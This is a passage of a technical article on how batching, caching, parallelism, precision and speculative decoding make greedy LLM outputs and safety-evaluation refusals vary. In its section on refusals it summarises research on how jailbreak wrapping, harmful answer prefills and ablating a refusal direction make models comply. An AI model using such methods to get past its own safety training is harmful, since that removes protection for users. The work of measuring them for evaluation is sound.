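With chunked prefill, the engine splits a long prompt into pieces and runs each piece alongside other requests, so that the prompt doesn't hold them up. Where the engine splits the prompt can depend on those requests. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives the example of two 6,000-token prompts and a limit of 8,192 tokens per chunk. The first chunk contains all of the first prompt and 2,192 tokens of the second. If the first prompt had 5,000 tokens, the second would be split after 3,192.

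Splitting a sequence into stored and new tokens can change how attention groups its sums, because some kernels process the stored keys and values separately from the new ones. Thinking Machines Lab gives an example with 80 stored tokens, 48 new ones and blocks of 32 tokens. The stored tokens take three blocks and the new ones take two, with the last block of each half full. Processing all 128 tokens together would take four full blocks.

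LMSYS tested SGLang by running Qwen3-8B on prompts that began with passages from the same long text. It placed the prompts in random batches, with chunked prefill on. In 50 trials, the prompts with a 2,048-token prefix produced between 10 and 18 different outputs, depending on the attention kernel. In SGLang's deterministic mode, they produced only one output.

Prefix caching lets the engine skip text it has already processed. It suits safety evaluations, where prompts often share a system prompt, the standing instructions placed before the user's message. *Fairway* (2026) describes how vLLM stores keys and values in blocks of 16 tokens and reuses a block only if everything before it also matches.

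Reusing a cached prefix can change the arithmetic in two ways. The engine processes fewer prompt tokens, which changes the shape of the matrices. The stored keys and values also come from an earlier pass, whose shape affected how they were rounded. Khan and Kumar R isolated this second effect in a related setting and found that values stored by passes over several tokens disturbed later one-token steps about as much as processing several tokens at once did.

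Whether the engine finds a stored prefix depends on what it has processed before and what it has since deleted to free memory. The engine may therefore use different arithmetic for the first prompt of an evaluation than for the second, so reordering the prompts can change the answers. Verma found that turning on prefix caching changed the text for about 51.5% of prompts on Qwen3-8B. In a separate control with the same model, repeated runs with identical settings changed fewer than 1%. Across three model families, turning on prefix caching changed the text for 30% to 52% of prompts.

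### CUDA graphs and compilation

Launching kernels one by one takes time, so an engine can record all the kernels in a step as a CUDA graph and replay them with a single command. Each graph fits only one batch size, so engines record graphs for a set of sizes and pad smaller batches to the next one up. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a batch of 31 tokens gets one dummy token and runs as 32. This removes some variation, since batches of 31 and 32 share a shape, but a 33rd token moves the whole batch to the next recorded size. With CUDA graphs off, the batch of 31 has its own shape.

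PyTorch's compiler, torch.compile, merges operations and replaces their kernels with new ones, which may add numbers in a different order. Such a change can easily go unnoticed, as a bug in vLLM shows. One of vLLM's automatic tests checks that two ways of generating text give identical greedy output in batch-invariant mode. The test passed in all 20 runs on A100 GPUs but failed intermittently on L4 GPUs.

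monishver11, in *Investigating Flaky test_eagle_dp*, traced the failures to two gaps. The matrix product that computes the logits had no batch-invariant version, and the compiler had generated its own RMSNorm kernel in place of the invariant one. vLLM's regular tests of batch invariance had missed the second gap because they ran without compilation on that type of GPU. An evaluator who had switched on the batch-invariant mode would have had no warning that part of the model was ignoring it.

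Some software also times several versions of a kernel on the local GPU and keeps the fastest. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) repeated such a search on the same GPU and got a different version for one of nine matrix shapes, because the fastest versions were too close in speed to rank reliably. If a server runs this search when it starts, a restart can change its arithmetic even if no settings have changed.

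### More GPUs, or different ones

Tensor parallelism divides the matrices of each layer among several GPUs. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, distinguish two ways of dividing them. If each GPU holds some of a weight matrix's columns, it can compute complete sums for those columns. If it holds some of the rows, it can compute only a part of every sum, and the GPUs have to add their parts together:

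XW = X₁W₁ + X₂W₂ + … + X_C W_C

X contains the tokens' vectors, W is the weight matrix and C is the number of GPUs. Each layer has two products of the second kind, one at the end of attention and one at the end of the feed-forward part. For a sum of 4,096 terms, two GPUs add 2,048 terms each and eight GPUs add 512 each. An operation called all-reduce then combines the partial sums. Changing the number of GPUs therefore changes the grouping even if every kernel is batch-invariant. Zhang and colleagues ran the same competition mathematics prompts on one, two, four and eight GPUs and got different outputs from each set-up.

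Dividing a matrix by columns across GPUs doesn't change the order of addition in batch-invariant kernels, but it may in an ordinary kernel, because each GPU gets a narrower matrix. For example, dividing 4,096 columns among four GPUs leaves 1,024 on each, which makes 8 tiles for a small batch instead of 32. The kernel may then split the sums further to fill the GPU.

The all-reduce can also change the order of addition. With two GPUs the order doesn't matter, because a + b and b + a always round to the same number. This fits LMSYS's statement that SGLang's deterministic mode worked on one or two GPUs but needed changes for more. In the common ring method, the partial sums pass from GPU to GPU, and different parts of the result can be added in different orders. Zhao and colleagues therefore list this method as dependent on a token's position in the batch, unlike most other operations. vLLM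 also warns that for some unusual layer sizes, its engine can switch between two all-reduce programs as the batch grows, even in batch-invariant mode.

Other ways of using several GPUs have simpler effects. Data parallelism gives each GPU a full copy of the model and a share of the requests, so its effect is the same as changing the batch size. Pipeline parallelism places different layers on different GPUs and does not split any sum across them.

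Moving to another GPU model can change both which kernel runs and the arithmetic inside it. Cooper and colleagues multiplied identical matrices of seven shapes on an A100, an L40S and an H100, using NVIDIA's standard library with FP32 computation. The results differed between the A100 and L40S for all seven shapes, between the H100 and L40S for five, and between the A100 and H100 for four. In each of these cases, 88% to 99% of the entries differed, by at most about five millionths of the output's scale. For 16-bit inputs, a GPU normally uses its matrix units, which cut off low-order bits in undocumented ways that vary between generations, so two GPUs can return different bits even if they add in the same order.

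Cooper and colleagues also found a difference between GPUs that came from the date in the system prompt rather than from rounding. Llama 3.2's chat template normally inserts the date, so runs on different days used different system prompts. This made outputs diverge on up to 37.6% of prompts in comparisons that otherwise showed no divergence.

### Speculative decoding and expert routing

Speculative decoding speeds up generation by having a small draft model, or a search for repeated phrases, propose the next few tokens. The main model checks them in one pass and keeps those before the first one it would not have chosen. In exact arithmetic, the greedy output is the same as without speculation. But checking four proposed tokens means processing five tokens in a pass (the last accepted token and the four proposals) rather than one, so the matrices have a different shape.

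In Khan and Kumar R's experiment, this changed 90 of 150 answers. To test whether the shape was responsible, they padded every pass after the initial prefill to five tokens, using dummy tokens. The answers with and without guesses then agreed on all 100 prompts. They also compared logits across pass widths. Widths of two and three gave identical logits, as did widths of four, five and six, but no wider pass gave exactly the same logits as a one-token pass at any position. One would expect this pattern from a library that switches kernels at certain sizes.

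The percentages come from a small model in a general-purpose library, though another test gave a similar result. *Evaluating Losslessness in Speculative Decoding Under Finite-Precision Inference* (Koziev, Sinev and Oseledets, 2026) studied a model that drafts and checks its own tokens by a method designed to leave the output unchanged. Across 1,190 prompts in BF16, only 45% of the answers exactly matched those from ordinary decoding.

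Mixture-of-experts models add a discrete choice inside the network. A layer has many smaller feed-forward networks, called experts, instead of a single one, and a router sends each token to the experts with the highest scores. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts per layer and uses eight for each token. If rounding swaps the eighth- and ninth-ranked experts, the token passes through different weights, which can turn a tiny difference into a much larger one.

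Close rankings are common. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) measured the gap between the last expert chosen and the first one rejected in two such models. The median gap was between 0.047 and 0.078, and 62% to 79% of decisions had a gap below 0.1. Adjacent BF16 numbers between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart, so router scores of that size would often be tied or one step apart. However, the study examined expert changes caused by compressing the weights, which usually alters the numbers far more than reordering addition does.

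Direct evidence that mixture-of-experts models are more sensitive to batching is weak. Verma ran one prompt in five batch contexts and repeated the test five times. The mixture-of-experts model gpt-oss-20b gave 3.8 different completions on average. Qwen3-30B-A3B, also a mixture-of-experts model, gave two, as did Qwen3-14B, which has no experts. The models differ in size and design, and Verma didn't record which experts each model used. Routing also adds no randomness of its own, since a router that gets the same inputs and does the same arithmetic picks the same experts. After Thinking Machines Lab replaced the kernels, all 1,000 completions from Qwen3-235B, another mixture-of-experts model, matched.

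### What an evaluator can control

An evaluator who uses a company's API usually can't inspect or fix these settings. Evaluators who run the model themselves have more control, but the defaults still favour speed. The *Reproducibility* page of vLLM's documentation says that the engine doesn't guarantee reproducible results by default. For an offline job, in which the evaluator supplies all the prompts, the evaluator can use a setting that makes the scheduling deterministic. On a live server, the only option is the batch-invariant mode, which is still in beta. Either way, vLLM guarantees reproducibility only on the same hardware and with the same version of the engine. The last column of the table applies to evaluators who run their own server.

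| Optimisation or choice | What can change the order of addition | Can the evaluator see or fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous batching, with split sums in RMSNorm and matrix products | The number of tokens in the batch | Yes, by repeating the same batches offline or using batch-invariant kernels |
| Chunked prefill | The lengths of other prompts in the queue | Yes, by running prompts alone or fixing where the cuts fall |
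| Prefix caching | Earlier requests and deletions from the cache | Yes, by switching it off |
| CUDA graphs | A batch that outgrows a recorded size, or switching graphs off | Yes, by keeping the setting and the recorded sizes the same |
| Compilation and kernel searches | A new software version or a new search at start-up | Partly; the settings are visible, but the chosen kernels are hard to inspect |
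| Tensor parallelism | The number of GPUs or the all-reduce method | Yes, by keeping both the same |
| GPU model | Different kernels, and different arithmetic inside the matrix units | Yes, by using the same model |
| Speculative decoding | The number of tokens checked in each pass | Yes, by switching it off |
| Expert routing | Any change above, which can tip a close ranking and send a token to another expert | Only indirectly, by fixing the arithmetic that produces the scores |

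## From a rounding difference to a different answer under greedy decoding

By the last layer, two serving stacks usually produce slightly different values for most of the logits, which commonly number between 32,000 and 152,000. Whether the text changes depends on how large these differences are compared with the gap between the leading candidate tokens, and on how many tokens the answer contains.

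### When the top token changes

Suppose one stack gives the leading token a logit of z₁ and the runner-up a logit of z₂, while another stack gives them z₁ + e₁ and z₂ + e₂. The other stack picks the runner-up if z₂ + e₂ > z₁ + e₁, which rearranges to

e₂ − e₁ > z₁ − z₂.

The right-hand side is the logit margin. The "errors" e₁ and e₂ are differences between the stacks, and neither stack has to be correct. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, prove that for a whole vocabulary, the top token changes exactly when at least one rival satisfies the inequality. If two logits tie exactly, the engine uses its tie-breaking rule to choose between them.

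Large errors can leave the chosen token unchanged if they shift the top two logits by similar amounts. With a margin of 0.1, errors of +0.30 on the top logit and +0.35 on the runner-up narrow the margin by only 0.05, so the token stays the same. Errors of −0.06 and +0.06 would narrow it by 0.12, so the token changes. The errors on two logits can differ by at most twice the largest error on any logit, so the token cannot change if its margin is larger than that.

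Yuan and colleagues print a real case, in which two BF16 runs on the same question agreed up to a certain token and then split. These are the leading candidates at that point:

| Candidate | Run that chose "know" | Run that chose "have" |
|---|---|---|
| know | 49.75% | 46.64% |
| have | 43.91% | 46.65% |
| need | 3.18% | 3.39% |
| 'm | 2.47% | 2.63% |

The softmax makes each probability proportional to the exponential of its logit, so the margin between two tokens' logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. In the run that chose "know", the margin was ln(49.75/43.91) = 0.125. In the other run, "have" led by about 0.0002, practically a tie. The errors on the two logits therefore differed by 0.125, just enough to reverse the order of the tokens.

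BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are exactly 0.125 apart. Yuan and colleagues don't print the logits, so we can only infer that they were BF16 numbers in that range, but the rest of the list supports this. The gap between "have" and "need" is about 2.62 in both runs, or 21 steps of 0.125, and the gap between "need" and "'m" is about 0.25, or two steps. Only "know" moved relative to the others, by one step. The simplest explanation is that its logit was close to the midpoint between two BF16 numbers and rounded up in one run and down in the other. An exact tie would have given "know" and "have" equal probabilities, so the remaining difference of 0.01 points must have another cause, perhaps the conversion to probabilities.

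### Close calls

Other measurements show the same step size. Khan and Kumar R recorded the margin at the first changed token in 296 answers from Qwen3-0.6B, after changing the batching, the padding or the number of tokens per pass. The median was 0.125 and the largest was 0.375. But a small margin doesn't guarantee a change. About 11% of all positions had a margin of 0.375 or less, which is roughly 14 in an answer of 125 tokens, yet 31% to 40% of the answers stayed the same under each change of method. *MarginGate* (2026) also found that batching rarely changes a token in greedy BF16 decoding and that the changes occur at near-ties.

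Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, tested the explanation by altering the margins. They fine-tuned a model with a penalty on small gaps between its top two logits, then changed the batch size as before. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the number of changed tokens fell by 35% and the share of diverging answers fell from 53.8% to 38.1%. The model lost 1.3 to 2.9 points of accuracy. The remaining changes still had a median margin of 0.125, as expected if the training made small margins rarer without making the floating-point arithmetic more accurate.

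Du and colleagues compared BF16 with FP16 on TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model. The answers diverged on 59 of 100 mathematics problems, and in 30 of those cases the top two logits were exactly tied in BF16. The error accumulated over the model's 22 layers was about the same size whether or not a token changed. Switching formats causes a larger numerical change than switching kernels, so the 59% rate doesn't apply to kernels. In both cases, though, a token changes when the gap between the top two logits is small enough for the error to change which one ranks first.

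The softmax also explains why high-probability tokens are hard to displace. If only two tokens have non-negligible probability and the leading one has probability p, a small change in the logit margin between them changes p by about p(1 − p) times that amount. A shift of 0.125 changes a probability of 50% by about 3 percentage points, but changes one of 99% by only about 0.12 percentage points. A token with 99% probability also has a logit at least ln(99) ≈ 4.6 above the next token's, or about 37 BF16 steps of 0.125.

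Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, observed this pattern on real hardware. They ran four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters in BF16 on three NVIDIA GPUs and a Huawei accelerator, with batches of 2 to 16 prompts and 50 runs per setting, and compared the token probabilities up to the point where any run diverged. The logits varied by similar amounts whatever the token's probability, but the probabilities varied noticeably between about 0.1 and 0.9 and hardly at all near 0 or 1. The results were similar across all four models and chips, and across versions of Google's Gemma 3 from 270 million to 12 billion parameters.

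Fu and colleagues conclude that models differ in stability mainly because some have more near-ties between candidate tokens or write longer answers, rather than because their arithmetic is noisier. If so, an evaluator could estimate a model's sensitivity from the token probabilities in a single run. They suggest this method but didn't test it against actual changes in benchmark results.

### One changed token, then a different text

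After the first changed token, the difference in text matters more than the difference in rounding. One text now contains "have" where the other has "know", and a different word can shift the later logits by far more than 0.125, so the texts usually continue to differ. Of the 59 TinyLlama answers that diverged, 24 also differed in length, by up to 236 tokens under a limit of 256.

The chance of a change somewhere in the answer grows with its length. If each token independently has probability p of being the first to change, the probability that an answer of n tokens diverges is

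1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With an illustrative p of 0.001, the probability of divergence is 9.5% after 100 tokens, 63% after 1,000 and more than 99.9% after 10,000. A model that reasons at length before answering can write 10,000 tokens, so even this small a risk per token makes divergence almost certain.

The risk of divergence varies from token to token. The second half of a long word is usually predictable, while the first word of a sentence may have several good candidates. The formula is still a fair guide to the average. When Khan and Kumar R had the model check four guessed tokens per pass, 32% of the answers had diverged by token 64 and 60% by token 128. A constant risk of 0.6% per token would give 32% and 54%.

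This also suggests that the risk per token stays roughly constant throughout the answer. *MarginGate* found no measurable drift in the stored keys and values before the first changed token, which supports this. However, Khan and Kumar R found that stored values can be a source of noise from the start.

### Twelve set-ups and three number formats

Yuan and colleagues measured how far these changes can move benchmark scores, using four models and 12 set-ups. Two of the models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, were reasoning models that could write up to 32,768 tokens per answer. The other two, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, answered more directly and were limited to 2,048 tokens. The benchmarks were AIME'24, MATH500 and three sets of programming problems.

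Yuan and colleagues ran vLLM with greedy decoding on 12 set-ups, covering every combination of GPU type (L40S or A100), number of GPUs (two or four) and batch size (8, 16 or 32 prompts). They repeated each set-up in BF16, FP16 and FP32, and each cell in the table gives the results in that order. The accuracy columns give the standard deviation across the 12 set-ups in percentage points, and the length column gives the standard deviation in tokens for an average problem.

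| Model | Accuracy, AIME'24 | Answer length, MATH500 | Accuracy, MATH500 | MATH500 problems whose text differed between set-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 / 5.74 / 0 | 2,774 / 2,090 / 139 | 1.04 / 1.12 / 0.12 | 99.6% / 86.0% / 5.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 / 6.00 / 0 | 4,015 / 2,518 / 146 | 1.59 / 0.73 / 0.23 | 100% / 87.8% / 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 / 0 / 0 | 53 / 15 / 0 | 0.83 / 0.36 / 0 | 90.2% / 37.6% / 1.8% |
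| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 / 1.30 / 0 | 124 / 41 / 3 | 0.94 / 0.34 / 0.13 | 77.6% / 36.0% / 9.2% |

(For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in FP32, the main text of the paper gives 2.2% instead of the 5.8% in its appendix.)

The 9.15 is a standard deviation in percentage points, equivalent to fewer than three of the 30 problems. The abstract rounds it to "up to 9% variation in accuracy". In the six A100 set-ups, the model solved between 11 and 16 problems in BF16 and 13 every time in FP32. The three set-ups with four L40S GPUs varied much more, with a standard deviation of 13.47 points, so they contribute substantially to the overall variation.

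Even so, the spread is large for a procedure with no deliberate randomness. Marking each of the 30 problems right or wrong by tossing a fair coin would give a standard deviation of 9.1 points. For this model on this test, changing the GPUs or the batch size had roughly the same effect as drawing a new random answer to every problem. Answer lengths also varied widely, with an average standard deviation of about 9,190 tokens per problem on AIME'24 in BF16.

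On MATH500, by contrast, the wording of almost every BF16 answer from the reasoning models changed in at least one set-up, but accuracy varied by only 1 to 1.6 points. With 500 problems, gains and losses are more likely to cancel out, and many different solutions lead to the same result.

Comparing number formats roughly tests the margin condition. If small margins are spread evenly near zero, errors one-seventh as large should change about one-seventh as many tokens. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MATH500, the top token's probability varied about one-seventh as much in FP16 as in BF16, and the first difference appeared about six times later, at token 395 on average instead of token 65. The agreement is poorer for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose first difference came less than three times later, though its much shorter answers leave less room for late divergence.

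An evaluator can't count on either large or small batches to make the answers more stable. Yuan and colleagues compared different GPU set-ups at the same batch size and found that token probabilities varied more across set-ups with small batches than with large ones. Fu and colleagues repeated runs on a single GPU, with other prompts filling the batch, and found that variation grew with the batch size. These results need not conflict, because the two studies made different comparisons.

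### How much error an answer tolerates

An evaluator who cares about the final answer rather than the exact wording can accept some rounding error. In *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference*, Zhu, Thai and colleagues (2026) tried to find out how much. They gave five models 200 multiple-choice questions from medical exams and let them reason for up to 4,096 tokens. An FP32 run on an H100 served as the reference. They then cut each kernel's output to between 3 and 22 fraction bits and counted how often the chosen letter changed. To measure the numerical error separately, they ran the reference text through each version and compared the final vectors before their conversion to logits.

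Zhu and colleagues report that answers rarely change until the numerical error passes a threshold, after which changes become much more common. They don't give the threshold's value, but they report that even 1% of BF16's mean squared error exceeds it. Because the errors are squared, 1% corresponds to errors a tenth of the usual size.

The results of their larger test, on 4,500 medical, legal and financial questions, look more gradual. The table gives those for Qwen3-14B, averaged over an A100, an H100 and an AMD MI300X. TF32 is a format with as many fraction bits as FP16, and HEAL is Zhu and colleagues' method for reducing rounding error.

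| Arithmetic | Mean squared error | Answers that differed from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 1.3 × 10⁻³ | 8.03% |
| FP16 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.84% |
| TF32 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.11% |
| HEAL, partial version | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.92% |
| HEAL, full version | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.07% |
| FP32 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.01% |

From BF16 to FP16, the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) shrinks by a factor of seven and the number of changed answers falls by about half. From the partial to the full version of HEAL, the typical error shrinks by a factor of ten and the number of changed answers falls by a factor of 13. The margin condition would produce this kind of curve. As small errors shrink further, fewer tokens have margins small enough to flip. Most long answers already diverge somewhere when errors are large, so more error adds fewer new cases. An evaluator can reasonably treat the threshold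 as the region where changes become rare, but some may still occur.

Whether an answer changes depends on the question as well as the arithmetic. Zhu and colleagues read the answers that changed and found that many, especially at high precision, came from questions on which the model had no stable answer to begin with. It gave arguments for several options in turn, and sometimes fell into a loop or never gave a final letter, which also counted as a change. A safety test probably includes similar prompts, on which the model assigns similar probabilities to refusing and complying.

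Du and colleagues found that changes in individual answers nearly cancelled out in the total score. On 100 grade-school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct solved nine only in BF16 and ten only in FP16, so 19% of the results changed while accuracy moved from 27% to 28%. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which solved 66% of the problems, only 2% of the results changed. This difference is consistent with changes being more common where a model is unsure, but two models are too few to establish a rule.

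### What sampling hides

Many evaluators use a temperature above zero instead of greedy decoding. The engine divides the logits by the temperature, turns them into probabilities and samples the next token. In the simplest method, it lays the probabilities end to end between 0 and 1, draws a random number and picks the token whose interval contains it. Fixing the random seed makes the engine draw the same random numbers on every run.

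A fixed seed doesn't prevent rounding from changing a sampled token, because rounding moves the boundaries between the tokens' intervals. At a temperature of 1, if the interval for "know" comes first, it ends at 0.4975 in one of the runs printed by Yuan and colleagues and at 0.4664 in the other. A random number of 0.48 would give "know" in the first run and "have" in the second. Only about 3% of random numbers fall in that gap, so this token is much less likely to change than under greedy decoding. But sampling can also change tokens that are safe under greedy decoding. If one token has a probability of 70% and its rival 30%, their logits differ by 0.85, far too much for an error of 0.125 to reverse their order. The same error would still move the boundary between them by about 2.6 percentage points.

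Without a fixed seed, answers vary from run to run even on a single stack, so an evaluator can't tell from one changed answer whether the stack contributed. Averaging over many runs largely removes this variation. Yuan and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7 in six A100 set-ups and averaged the AIME'24 accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B within each. In BF16, the standard deviation of these averages across set-ups was 1.72 points with 16 runs per set-up and 0.37 points with 64.

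Yuan and colleagues argue that low precision adds variance on top of the intended randomness, so BF16 needs more runs. Their MATH500 results for this model support that, with a standard deviation across four runs of 0.32 points in BF16 and 0.10 in FP32. On AIME'24 with 64 runs, however, FP32 varied more than BF16, with a standard deviation of 0.74 points. Most of that FP32 variation is probably ordinary sampling noise. They recommend reporting the average of several sampled runs with error bars, or using FP32 for a single greedy run.

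A repeatable greedy score may also poorly represent how a model behaves when users sample from it. In FP32, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved 43.3% of the AIME'24 problems under greedy decoding in all six A100 set-ups. Over 64 sampled runs, it averaged between 53.4% and 55.6%. The number format explains little of this gap, since the greedy BF16 runs averaged 45.6%. In a safety test, one greedy refusal doesn't show how often the model would comply with the same prompt when sampled.

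Averaging cancels only errors that go in both directions. If a stack consistently makes a compliant opening more likely, for instance because it uses a coarser number format, the shift affects every sampled run, and adding runs only gives a more precise measurement of it. With one sampled answer per prompt, a small shift of this kind is easy to mistake for chance.

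## Refusals that change with batch size

A changed token rarely turns a refusal into a harmful answer. Once a model has written that it cannot help, a different word usually changes only the wording of the refusal. A change at the start of the answer matters more, because the model may open with "I" in one batch and refuse, then open with "Sure" in another and comply. How often batching changes a safety label therefore depends largely on how often the logit margin is small at the first few tokens.

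### The opening words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured how much refusals depend on the first words of the answer. Given 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and a Gemma model began with "I am unable" in 96.7%. They also tested the base versions of Llama and Gemma, which have had no safety training, with and without a refusal supplied as the start of the answer. Without one, base Llama gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions and base Gemma to 85.4%. When the answer started with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. Base models learn from ordinary text that people who write such a phrase seldom go on to do what they have just declined to do.

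Harmful openings have the opposite effect. When Qi and colleagues started a safety-trained model's answer with the first tokens of a harmful one, the share of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50% as they supplied more tokens. They also compared the token probabilities of safety-trained and base models along harmful answers, and found that the two differed mainly in the first few positions. They think this happens because training examples almost never show a refusal after a harmful beginning, so the model gets little practice at switching to one.

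Other training methods affect later parts of the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a staged method suppressed harmful text 2.7 times as strongly as a standard one between tokens 20 and 100. A model trained this way should recover more often if rounding leads it to start a harmful answer, although the paper tested deliberate attacks rather than rounding.

The word that makes a response a refusal can also come slightly later. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), 87 of 91 greedy refusals opened with "I'm sorry, but I", so that word, such as "cannot", was the seventh token. A near-tie between "cannot" and "can't" at that position could change the text without changing the label.

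### Before the first word

A model has largely computed whether it will refuse by the time it writes anything. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) computed a direction from the difference between a model's average internal vectors for harmful and harmless instructions. Chat models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions began to comply when the researchers removed this component at every layer and token. Adding it made the models refuse harmless instructions.

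*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found that they differ, though steering a model along any of them had much the same effect on its behaviour. *Minionese* (2026), in a review of the field, describes evidence from Zhao and colleagues that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. The harmfulness signal appears at the instruction and the refusal signal at the tokens just after it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) likewise found the clearest safety signal at the header tokens that introduce the assistant's answer. The engine processes these tokens during prefill, so rounding differences in prefill, as well as in decode, can affect a refusal.

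Some refusals are borderline because a prompt's position along such a direction is a matter of degree. In *SafeStart*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026) traced each step from that position to a changed label. They studied mixture-of-experts models served with fewer experts per token than usual, which saves time but disturbs the model far more than rounding does. They wrapped 472 harmful requests in a jailbreak that tells the model not to refuse. On Qwen1.5-MoE, 101 answers went from safe to harmful, and 92 of those already differed at the first token.

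The shortcut pushed 99.6% of this model's refusals towards the harmless side of the refusal direction. The refusals that turned into harmful answers had moved no further than the ones that held, but the model had been less confident in them to begin with. Among the third of refusals with the least probable first token, 70% flipped, compared with 13% of the third with the most probable. The margin condition explains this pattern, but it does not fit every model. On DeepSeek-MoE-16B, the first token did not account for the increase in harmful answers.

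The topic of a request also affects how close it is to the boundary. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) ran 876 harmful prompts 20 times each, at temperatures from 0 to 1, and labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. On average, the most common label covered 99% of a prompt's answers for requests about self-harm, 86% for hacking and 57% for copyrighted material. Prompts with words like "bomb" or "kill" were more stable than others. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword and calls the analysis exploratory, but the gap for copyright is large. A benchmark with many copyright requests will probably look less reproducible than one about weapons, even on the same server.

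### Three small models

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026), a workshop paper by an independent researcher, provides the most direct evidence on batching and refusals. Its four studies, labelled A to D, all use greedy decoding and compare answers to the same prompt under different serving conditions. The safety prompts include harmful requests, jailbreaks and questions that test for social bias, while the capability prompts test knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness. Because some safety prompts test for bias, a changed safety label is not always a refusal flip (a change between refusing and complying).

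Study A covers 31,410 scored rows from three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. A row is one prompt scored under two or more conditions, such as batch sizes from 1 to 32. With automatic scoring, labels changed in 0.51% of safety rows and 0.14% of capability rows. In a smaller rerun on selected prompts, the rates were 1.68% and 0.42%, respectively. On these figures, batching changes safety labels about four times as often as capability labels.

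One reviewer read 63 rows flagged as possible changes in behaviour and accepted 17 as real. The rest were scoring errors, such as a reworded refusal that the scorer failed to recognise. Kadadekar puts the corrected rate at about 0.16%, or one or two prompts in 1,000.

The 0.16% figure is rough. Kadadekar does not show the calculation, but 17 flips at that rate imply about 10,600 rows, or a third of the total. If the rows were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 0.09% to 0.26%, but the true interval is wider because the same prompt can appear at several batch sizes. No second reviewer checked the judgements.

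The correction also nearly closes the gap between safety and capability, since the corrected safety rate is 0.16% and the uncorrected capability rate is 0.14%. Kadadekar gives no corrected capability rate, but a scorer is less likely to misjudge a multiple-choice answer than a reworded refusal. Scoring errors may therefore account for most of the apparent excess of safety changes.

However, the same test would probably produce more flips in BF16. Kadadekar served the models in FP16, and Yuan and colleagues saw fewer changed answers in FP16 than in BF16.

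### Fifteen models

Study B extended the test to 15 models and 127,224 records. The models were still small, mostly between 1 and 3 billion parameters, and some were quantized (their weights were stored at lower precision). Between 0.00% and 2.39% of safety labels changed, depending on the model. Across all the models, safety labels changed 0.94 times as often as capability labels, so Study B did not replicate the excess of safety changes in Study A.

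Kadadekar looked for a way to identify the fragile models in advance. The type of safety training did not help, as the average flip rates of the four types differed by at most 0.28 percentage points, though 15 models are too few to rule out a difference. The share of answers whose text changed with batch size was a much better predictor, correlating at 0.909 with the safety flip rate.

Part of that correlation is automatic, because a label can change only if the text does. Kadadekar found the correlation in 15 models and did not test it on new ones. It could still be useful, because checking whether two sets of answers match exactly needs no scorer. An evaluator could run that check first, then look more closely at the models whose answers change most.

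The rates in Study B come from automatic pattern matching without a manual check. If the scorer's error rate were the same as in Study A, the highest rate would fall from 2.39% to about 0.65%. This only indicates how much scoring errors could matter, because the error rate may differ for other models.

### Other users' requests

Study C kept the batch size at eight and varied which other requests were in the batch. An effect would mean that one user's prompts could change whether the model refuses another user's. Kadadekar found no overall effect in 14,250 records, but the study could reliably detect only changes of at least 4.7 percentage points, about 30 times the corrected rate in Study A.

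The engine also groups requests into batches automatically, and Kadadekar could confirm that the prompts had shared a batch in only 22.1% of cases. If none of the others did, a real effect of 20 points would show up as about 4.4 points, which the study could have missed. A null result was to be expected anyway, because the batch size was fixed and other requests normally affect a token's result only through the shape of the batch. However, the lengths of those requests could still change that shape.

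Study C had only 31 flips, but 28 of them were towards unsafe answers. The 95% interval Kadadekar gives for that share, 75% to 97%, treats the flips as independent. They come from three conditions, and the reported percentages are consistent with 8 of 9, 9 of 10 and 11 of 12 flips being towards unsafe answers. If the same borderline prompts flipped in each condition, there may be only about a dozen separate cases. Kadadekar does not report how many distinct prompts were involved. Kadadekar also describes the scoring inconsistently, as pattern matching in the list of limitations and as the work of a 7-billion-parameter judge model in the appendix.

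Study A leaned slightly towards unsafe answers, by 26 flips to 18, while Study B leaned towards refusal, by 159 to 81. Kadadekar concludes that the direction depends on the models tested. It may also depend on which prompts are borderline. A given pair of kernels always pushes a particular near-tie the same way, so a small set of prompts can produce a lopsided count without any general tendency. These results don't support the claim that batching makes models less safe or safer.

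### The same prompts with batch-invariant kernels

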